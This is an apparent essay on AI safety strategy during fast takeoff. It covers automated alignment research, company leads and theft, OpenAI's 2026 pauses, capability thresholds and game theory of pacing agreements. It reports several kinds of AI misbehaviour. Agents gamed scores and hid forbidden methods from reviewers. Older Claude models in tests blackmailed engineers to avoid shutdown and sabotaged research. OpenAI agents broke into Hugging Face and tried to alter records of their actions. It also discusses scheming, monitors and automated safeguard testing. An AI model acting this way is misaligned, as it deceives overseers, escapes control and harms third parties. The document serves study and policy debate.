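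AI is also useful for testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out to build a system at least as good as hundreds of outside testers at getting past its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This kind of work suits automation because an attempt to get past a filter either works or fails.

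### Research without a reliable score

Much alignment research has no such clear result. A developer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, and eventually whether customers will pay for the new model. But nobody can safely and directly test whether a model would misuse the power to cause a catastrophe. Researchers therefore rely on substitute tests, and an AI can score well on those without solving the problem.

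This happened repeatedly in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Some agents found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

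Carlsmith replies that research doesn't need a single reliable score. Biologists and physicists rarely have one, but they still catch many of their mistakes through experiments and mathematics. Much alignment research works the same way, for example when researchers test whether punishing a model for stating bad intentions merely teaches it to hide them. Alignment research is in some respects easier than biology, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

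He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people can't check an answer by experiment or proof before they have to rely on it. This includes deciding which dangers to look for, or whether the evidence as a whole justifies releasing a system. As in philosophy, people have to judge the arguments by thinking about them, and they often keep disagreeing. MIRI's doubt that researchers would recognise a working solution is strongest here. A million AI researchers could do generations of work quickly, but that would not help if people chose the wrong result.

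*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automating safety research could lead to disaster even if no AI is scheming. In the plan it criticises, AI agents help assemble the evidence that each new generation of AI is safe, and take over the research once they do all of it better than people. Much of this work is hard to supervise, so the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

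Using more AI reviewers might not help much. If three independent reviewers each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they might all miss it 10% of the time. In both cases, the developer would see three favourable reviews whenever all three miss the flaw.

One of Carlsmith's two main answers to the evaluation problem is that it also holds back capabilities research and other profitable uses of AI, so companies have good reason to solve it. An AI that praises a manager's bad plan for training a model, for example, wastes the company's money. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is only partly reassuring. A company can try again after a failed training run, but it may not be able to after a mistaken safety assessment. Companies might also concentrate on automating AI research and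 learn to automate work that is harder to measure only late in the takeoff.

His other, more promising answer is for developers to automate the research that people can check, then use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. Researchers can run such experiments before any takeoff begins. But a method that reveals planted mistakes may miss other kinds that researchers haven't thought to plant.

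People can also judge research partly by who produced it. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy problems, test whether it does honest work on harder ones that they can still check, and use the result to decide how far to trust it on problems they can't. This helps only if good behaviour carries over from the problems they can check to those they can't.

### Whether alignment training carries over

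*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in older Claude models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes in fictional tests. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in very similar situations. This reduced its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

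The most efficient training data looked quite different from the tests. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, without having to act itself. Training on them worked as well as training on the largest dataset of test-like examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

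Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI behaving well also helped. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results show that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but also that a single test score is a poor guide. The test-like examples and the advice produced similar scores, so an automated researcher with only those scores could not have known that the advice worked better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like examples, had a blackmail rate close to zero but still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in unfamiliar situations. Training directly on a test can therefore leave a problem unfixed and make it harder to detect.

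By December, another group at Anthropic was less optimistic. Jack Lindsey, of the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who were reporting the methods that had worked best. An automated researcher could search through many more methods than people can, but it would also produce many more fixes that work only in narrow contexts, and someone would have to catch them.

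Understanding what happens inside a model would make this much easier. If researchers could see what an AI was trying to do, they could trust some of its work without being able to check every result. Lindsey's team had long hoped to explain neural networks completely, but this proved difficult. The team now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from its own ambitious attempts a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

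Simpler tools may still help. Lindsey reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Some evidence also suggests that networks are easier to understand than researchers thought. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of network and increased the network's prediction error by only 2.9%. It is unclear whether this is also true of the leading companies' secret designs. Even 18 months could be too long if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

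### Cheating and sabotage

The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study sometimes cheated. A monitor examined the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent had tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the confirmed cheating produced the method that the researchers finally reported. However, these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and cheating would be harder to count if they were.

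A scheming AI would be more dangerous, because it might want the safety research to fail. It could insert mistakes people were unlikely to find, or deliberately do worse work than it was capable of. Checking the results might expose the mistakes but would not reveal good ideas the AI had withheld.

In 2025, Carlsmith considered it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. If AI research is automated soon, the first systems to do it may resemble those models. This is an unusual advantage of early arrival, since AI built many years from now might work very differently. Researchers could also divide the work into short tasks, so that no single system would need long-term goals.

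The evidence that AI models are not scheming is weaker now than it was in 2025. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to change the records of what they had done. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Automated research would probably also involve many agents, and a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. None of this shows that the models are scheming.

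If developers did suspect scheming, they could still use the AI, under tight restrictions, for research whose results people can check thoroughly, until they learned how to prevent scheming. Carlsmith says this idea "should scare us" and that developers should look for another plan first. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, explains that such restrictions might not work for long, because people may eventually be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. Different safety methods could then fail at about the same time, possibly before AI becomes superhuman at most things.

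### How much labour goes to safety

If a frontier developer could run a million AI researchers, assigning 1% of them to safety would provide 10,000, more than most companies' research staff today. But they would need compute for their experiments, which the company could otherwise use to improve its models. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few experts and few examples of good work for an AI to learn from. Developers would need to work hard to collect more examples and build suitable tools.

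Companies already have a commercial reason to fix flattery and other common faults that customers notice. They have less reason to search for rare failures that might matter only in much more powerful systems. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work the companies do, since even METR did not get to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is pessimistic about using AI to speed up safety research. It argues that the industry has persuaded itself it can work out how to control superintelligence "on the fly". It doesn't expect the leading company to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the danger. If this is right, AI could be capable of excellent safety research and still not have enough time to do it.

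Carlsmith likewise thinks that slowing capabilities remains extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds. In the earlier example, where safety finishes eight months late, extra AI labour alone could not close the gap, because the year of safety work that can't be hurried takes longer than the whole capabilities programme. But if the developer moved enough AI labour from capabilities to safety that AI sped up capabilities work only fivefold and safety work twentyfold, both programmes would finish after about 14 months. A rival that kept its AI working on capabilities would finish almost six months earlier.

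## What a single company can do at short notice

If a developer delays its work by six months so that its safety research can catch up, it will stay in front only if it started more than six months ahead of the next developer. Using up this lead is the only way a company can gain time without a rival or a government agreeing to anything.

### The lead as a budget

Suppose the nearest rival is four months behind on the same path, so that it has today the models the front-runner had four months ago. If the front-runner stops advancing now, the rival will catch up in four months, whether progress is slow, fast or accelerating.

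The front-runner can also slow down instead of stopping. At half its normal pace it loses half a month every month, and the rival draws level after eight. At a fraction p of its normal pace it has

4 / (1 − p) months.

The front-runner can take one long pause or spread the delay over years, but either way the delay adds up to four months by the time the rival catches up.

Faster progress changes only how much AI labour fits into the budget, which is a reason to use the lead late, when each month of it is worth most. But the five-year safety programme in the earlier example included a year of work that AI could not speed up. Only four months of that work would fit after the company stopped, so the company would have to start it at least eight months before stopping.

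Waiting too long also sets a front-runner back further when progress is fast, because one that waits until month 5 is a month behind rivals who achieve more in a month than they used to.

Rivals catch up at different speeds. One with too few chips, moving at half the front-runner's speed, would need eight months to make the progress the front-runner made in four, while one that learns from the front-runner's published research might need two. A company that is level with its rivals has no lead to use up, so it falls behind from the first day of a pause.

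### What theft does to the budget

A rival can also close the gap by stealing. If it copies a model's weights, it has the finished model and needs only enough hardware to run it. If it steals the training recipe (the algorithms, data and settings), it still has to carry out the training, which can take three months at the frontier. For a front-runner with a four-month lead that stops today, the budget might look like this:

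| What the rival has stolen | Months until it draws level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The recipe, today | 3 |
| The recipe, two months ago | 1 |
| The weights, today | about 0 |

The risk of theft shortens the lead a company can expect to have. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone steals the weights, the front-runner's four-month lead will last about 3.1 months on average. At 30% a month, it will last only 1.8. The company could easily keep relying on its lead after losing it, because it may not learn of the theft until the rival's model appears.

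There is an exception in a scenario from Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's rough roadmap, as retold in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. In this scenario, American companies cooperate but have poor security, and Chinese developers advance mostly by using leaked American models and algorithms. The Americans would lose almost none of their lead by slowing down early, because the Chinese developers would slow down too. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the American companies might then go only as fast as China could by itself.

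Relying on it is risky, since nobody outside the Chinese companies would know for certain how much of their progress came from leaks.

### Four plans for different amounts of will

A lead helps only if someone is willing to use the time it provides. In 2025 Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans for preventing an AI takeover by how much time political or company will could provide. The AI Futures Project restated them in *AI 2040*, and Mowshowitz summarises them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

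| Plan | Who has to be willing | What they do | Time this might buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The American and Chinese governments | Agree to slow down | About ten years |
| B | The American government | Holds back rival projects by sabotage | As long as the sabotage works |
| C | The leading company | Spends its own lead on safety | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | A few safety staff | Do what they can while the company races | Almost none |

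The AI Futures Project would otherwise expect superintelligence in 2030, but in its scenario superintelligence arrives ten years later, in 2040. The group also considered a Plan S, a complete shutdown, but thought such an agreement would be unstable. Mowshowitz says the world was on Plan D until the spring of 2026 and mostly still is.

Plan C is the most that one company can do alone. Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company keep developing its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety research, and only then pause. The company would use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy, then hand over the management of further AI development to it. It would have to keep part of its lead in reserve, because the AI would also need time to proceed carefully. The company would pause earlier if it could no longer control AI of that ability, or if its lead was unusually long.

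The roadmap treats the present as a preparation phase, which ends when AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. After that, scheming becomes a serious concern and AI becomes very useful for safety work. Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold speed-up at Anthropic, which would mean the company has already passed this point. Greenblatt's own estimate from the summer was 1.7 times, which is below the threshold. A company that can't tell which phase it is in will find it hard to decide when to pause.

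Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a few months is too little time. They also expect real companies to do worse. As people become too slow to follow what is happening, companies would pass, without ever deciding to, the points at which they should have stopped or handed over.

In a more drastic option in the roadmap, the leading company stops improving its AI, lets others overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it then gives away. The four-month limit no longer applies, because the company is no longer trying to stay ahead. But the new leader might not use the research properly, and Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to this plan.

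Under Plan D, the company's leaders are not willing to commit much to reducing the risk. Buck Shlegeris argues in *Ten people on the inside* that even ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk from a careless company. Most people worried about extreme risks would be outside the company, so he wants them to prepare research that the ten could easily use. This takes few resources and can be done years in advance, but it can't help with anything that requires the company to wait.

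### A plan for a three-month delay

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked what a company should do if it expected to have AI as good as its top researchers by 2027 and would accept at most three months' delay. He assumed that alignment methods would not improve dramatically and that nobody would stop racing. On those assumptions he wanted the company, at a minimum, to prevent theft of the model's weights and to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research was not scheming successfully.

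To get there, the company would keep its models' written reasoning readable, monitor their actions much more closely, and restrict them as if they might be scheming. It would also study scheming in experiments, test its models more thoroughly and improve its security. Hobbhahn compared this to asking whether a car could at least have brakes. Some of the security work takes years, so the company has to start well before it needs the protection. In the invented calendar's notation, P is several years and W is three months, so nearly all the work has to happen in H, the head start.

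One reader objected that the plan left out governments. Hobbhahn had assumed that they would not react in time, so the plan did not include work that might make them react. A government could demand better security, oversee the companies or restrain the race between them, none of which a single developer can do. Another reader thought that several of the steps Hobbhahn called essential were only helpful, since a company with mediocre security might still get lucky.

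The objection about governments looks stronger now than it did then. When OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026, it told the US administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). *AI 2040*, the most detailed plan since Hobbhahn's, depends almost entirely on governments. Hobbhahn's first reaction to it, quoted by Mowshowitz, was that "too many low probability things have to go right". On reflection, he decided that this was because the problem is hard, and that *AI 2040* was the best plan available.

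Hobbhahn also asked companies to publish their plans so that others could criticise them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the plans they had published by then. Anthropic promised to make a case that it had found the most immediate risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind promised that its internal councils would review a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. These commitments establish who will look at a problem, but not how the company would use three months if it had them.

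One part of Hobbhahn's plan is now harder to carry out because the newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another part, closer monitoring, advanced quickly in 2026, but only after something had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk, and that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. It adds that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI immediately halted the research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume.

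On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. On 18 August the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

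The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, and OpenAI had previously used it only for the work the company thought most dangerous. This extra computing would be needed indefinitely, but a company may find that easier to accept than a pause. If monitoring slowed all of a company's research by 10%, it would take 40 months to use up a four-month lead.

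The second pause came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. In its safety case for the run, a structured argument from evidence that the risk was acceptable, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

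The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found further weaknesses.

During the pause the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Engineers can base an aircraft's safety case on decades of experience with similar aircraft, whereas each new AI model may behave in ways that its predecessors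 did not. The September case failed because a barrier had a gap in it, which is a much more ordinary problem and easier to fix. But the failure also suggests that the reliability of the documents is limited by the quality of the checks behind them.

By November OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. It had a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The order may come much later than the problem, because a monitoring alert can take up to 30 minutes to reach a person, who may need another 30 to rule out a false alarm.

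The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about a fifth of a four-month lead. The true delay was probably different, since other work continued and the largest run waited for longer. The pauses show that a company can stop important work within days and survive commercially, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for three months, particularly with a rival about to overtake it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company says the pause hurt it competitively and wants rules that would also bind its rivals.

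Anthropic did not pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This may be true, but OpenAI presumably believed something similar about its own safeguards in June.

In late September OpenAI also held back the release of a new model that had not met the company's standards for staying within its authority and accurately reporting its actions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the fault. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less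 change we see."

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Frontier developers try to decide in advance when to act. They define a level of dangerous capability, test each model for it, and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. In a fast takeoff, this should save time because developers won't have to start debating what counts as dangerous after the danger has appeared.

Astra is the best example of a threshold working. OpenAI began to act on 7 August, when it had only preliminary evidence, and confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed its response by 25 days. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

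But Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were classified below it, and the company's strictest rules did not apply to them. OpenAI had set the threshold by what a model could do in principle, and a large group of weaker agents with reduced safeguards was still able to do damage.

The promises attached to thresholds are also looser than they sound. Fortune reports that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the Critical level. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, and lets OpenAI's leaders reject their own safety group's advice, with oversight from a board committee. Fortune (2025) noted that a clause lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite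 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as Astra approached the threshold.

There are legitimate reasons for this. Most of the framework dated from 2023 and rested on guesses about models that did not yet exist, and some of the changes made the rules stricter. Anthropic, however, loosened its rules. Axios reports that in February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. A company can reasonably fear that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. That fear will be greatest in a fast takeoff, when a promise to pause matters most, so a promise that gives way to it will offer the least protection then.

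It is harder to set a threshold for automated AI research than for hacking, because no single test measures how much AI is speeding up a company's work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company relied heavily on a staff survey that had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. It would probably have rejected that conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence.

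By August the tests had become even less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, points out that models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests of research ability. These tests can no longer distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence. It also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in the automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board could have asked for an outside review of the company's report but had not.

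METR later found that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so the finding does not mean that everyone had missed a disaster. But METR's review appeared in November, when the models had existed for about four months, and that is all the time the front-runner in the example has.

How far a model can overshoot a threshold depends on the delay and on the speed of progress. If a capability doubles every d months and a company needs m months to notice a crossing and act on it, the capability will by then have grown by a factor of

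2^(m/d).

Anthropic's August report covered six months. Suppose a model crosses a threshold just after one report closes, and the company needs a month after the next one to respond, so the delay m is 7 months. Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, so by the time the company responded, the time horizon would be almost four times the threshold. If progress were twice as fast, it would be about 15 times the threshold. To be safe, the company would have to set the threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level in the first case and a fifteenth in the second.

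Companies do test models between reports, so seven months is close to the worst case. With monthly checks and an immediate response, the overshoot would be only about 20% at today's pace and 50% at twice that pace. Frequent testing matters much more than choosing a precise threshold, provided the tests are still informative. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research work Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A company that checked this figure twice a year could find that the automated share of its research had gone from almost nothing to a quarter between checks.

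A company's self-set thresholds can probably trigger in time for hacking and similar dangers, even if progress speeds up a good deal, because the company can test for these directly and often. Thresholds for automated research are already late or nearly late, with progress perhaps only twice as fast as before. A company could compensate by acting on the first plausible sign that a threshold has been crossed, as OpenAI did with Astra, and accepting some false alarms. But each false alarm would use up part of its four-month lead, and enough of them would leave no lead for responding to a real one.

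## Slowing down by agreement

A company that slows down alone can delay only until its competitors catch up. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, and the delay could last much longer. This is difficult because each would gain most if it kept going while the others slowed down.

### What a slowdown would buy

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how far to go. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve without stopping progress altogether. In a temporary pause, developers stop some or all capabilities work until a set date or until they meet a condition, such as making their models hard to steal. A long prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

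In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a developer produces a significantly more capable model, during which the developer could not use that model to improve the next ones. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much delay each version would cause.

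| Length of wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a simulation with wide uncertainty. Lifland assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, assumptions he calls generous. The later milestone moves further, probably because every new generation of models has to wait again. Postponing a single pre-training run causes much less delay. Lifland estimates that a six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continued.

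On the invented calendar, the licensing office would open too late even with the longer wait. Its 18 months of preparation began when AI automated AI research, so a delay helps only if it lengthens the time between that milestone and the danger. If AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is used as a proxy for the danger, the wait adds 1.5 to 3 months to that time, and the office would still open at least nine months late.

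How much delay the world needs depends mainly on how long safety research takes. Amodei believes spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI's help. If MIRI is right that alignment could take several generations of researchers, only a prohibition would last long enough.

### A game for two developers

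Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or race. If one or both race, the probability of disaster is p, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If there is no disaster, a developer that races alone gets 10 and its rival gets 1, but if both race, each gets 5. If both pace, there is no risk of disaster and each gets 6. The table shows what each choice is worth to a developer on average.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
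|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 6 | 1 × (1 − p) |
| Developer races | 10 × (1 − p) | 5 × (1 − p) |

At a 10% risk, if its rival paces, a developer gets 9 by racing and 6 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 4.5 by racing and 0.9 by pacing. Each developer therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4.5, when they could have had 6 by both pacing. Both would prefer a rule that made them both pace, which may be why companies that race so hard also ask for regulation.

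Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or slow down, and if either races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 6. If disaster is avoided, each gets 5 when both race, and when only one races, that developer gets 10 and the other gets 1. An agreement to slow down holds without enforcement only if 6 is at least 10 × (1 − p), which means p has to be at least 0.4. But racing is stable at any p below 1, because a developer whose rival is racing expects 5 × (1 − p) from racing too and only 1 × (1 − p) from slowing down. Two developers who both think a race would probably end in disaster can therefore keep racing, each because the other does.

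At these high risks, trust can end the race. If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability q, it does better to pace when

q ≥ 2(1 − p) / (3p).

At p = 0.5, a developer will race unless it is at least 67% confident that its rival will pace. At p = 0.8, 17% confidence is enough. Below p = 0.4, the required confidence exceeds 100%, so a developer would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

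Checking can deter cheating when the risk is lower. Suppose each developer paces until it catches the other racing, then starts racing too. A developer that cheats gets 10 × (1 − p) if its rival doesn't find out, and 5 × (1 − p) if it does. At a 10% risk, a two-in-three chance of being caught leaves nothing to gain from cheating, even if the only punishment is that the rival starts racing too. But the rival has to find out early enough to catch up. In a fast takeoff, a developer that cheats and gets a few months ahead might keep most of the prize.

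Penalties help when checks are less reliable. At a 10% risk, cheating on a rival that paces is worth 9, and an average penalty of 3 removes the gain from cheating. A fine of 6 with a 50% chance of discovery gives that average. If the average penalty is above 3.6, pacing is the better choice even against a rival that races, so neither developer has to trust the other.

| Chance that a race ends in disaster | Trust needed, with no checks or penalties | Chance of discovery needed, with no penalties | Average penalty needed if each trusts the other | Average penalty needed with no trust |
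|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no amount is enough | 67% | 3 | 3.6 |
| 20% | no amount is enough | 50% | 2 | 3.2 |
| 30% | no amount is enough | 29% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 67% | none | none | 2 |
| 80% | 17% | none | none | 0.8 |

The payoffs are invented, and real pacing would not be perfectly safe. If it ended in disaster 10% of the time, mutual pacing would be worth 5.4 and would hold only if p were at least 0.46. Real developers also disagree about p, so one may be ready to pace while the other still expects to gain by racing. The game counts only the developers' interests, although a disaster would harm everyone else too.

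Experience so far fits the game. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that no developer could be confident that the others would follow.

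### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. He writes that studying the alignment of those early models was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn much more from them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of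 billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support where the law would otherwise prevent agreement. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. Developers would keep training models throughout, but take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

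Senior people at rival companies had similar worries. Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued that developers should voluntarily slow down until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

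*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law based on the plan. The law would include the waiting period and let the government block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside the company. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that people can build AI safely.

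Lifland welcomes the waiting period but disagrees with Amodei about what else to limit. Amodei would stop a developer from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the compute that developers use for AI research. Inspectors can measure compute, but Anthropic's thresholds for automated research have already proved hard to measure. However, a cap would slow careful and careless developers alike, so it would not reward a company for making its models safer.

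### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of alignment training and once led the US government's AI safety institute, wants developers to stop improving their algorithms now. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continued at full speed. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

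Christiano's main argument is that theft could make it hard for developers to slow down. Suppose a developer builds very powerful AI, sees it misbehaving and wants to stop. If China has stolen the weights or the research secrets, stopping no longer keeps the technology from spreading, so the developer will feel pressure to continue. Christiano therefore wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and secrets. This would restore the lead that theft takes away, so they could slow down later.

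The pause would be temporary in principle, but it might last a long time. Some security work takes years, and a developer could meet Christiano's condition and still have no reliable method of alignment. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, so he wants developers to be able to slow down partway through it.

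*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if AI development continues at full speed. In the game, a developer that believed this would slow down if it were at least 67% confident that its rival would too. A developer that put the risk at 10% would race unless somebody checked on it or threatened a penalty.

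### Plan A, a draft treaty and the Manchester Compact

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, the United States and China gain ten years by agreeing in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Publishing research lowers the reward for racing alone, because a developer cannot keep a secret advantage. It also lets governments see what developers are doing, though enforcing the agreement takes much more than that.

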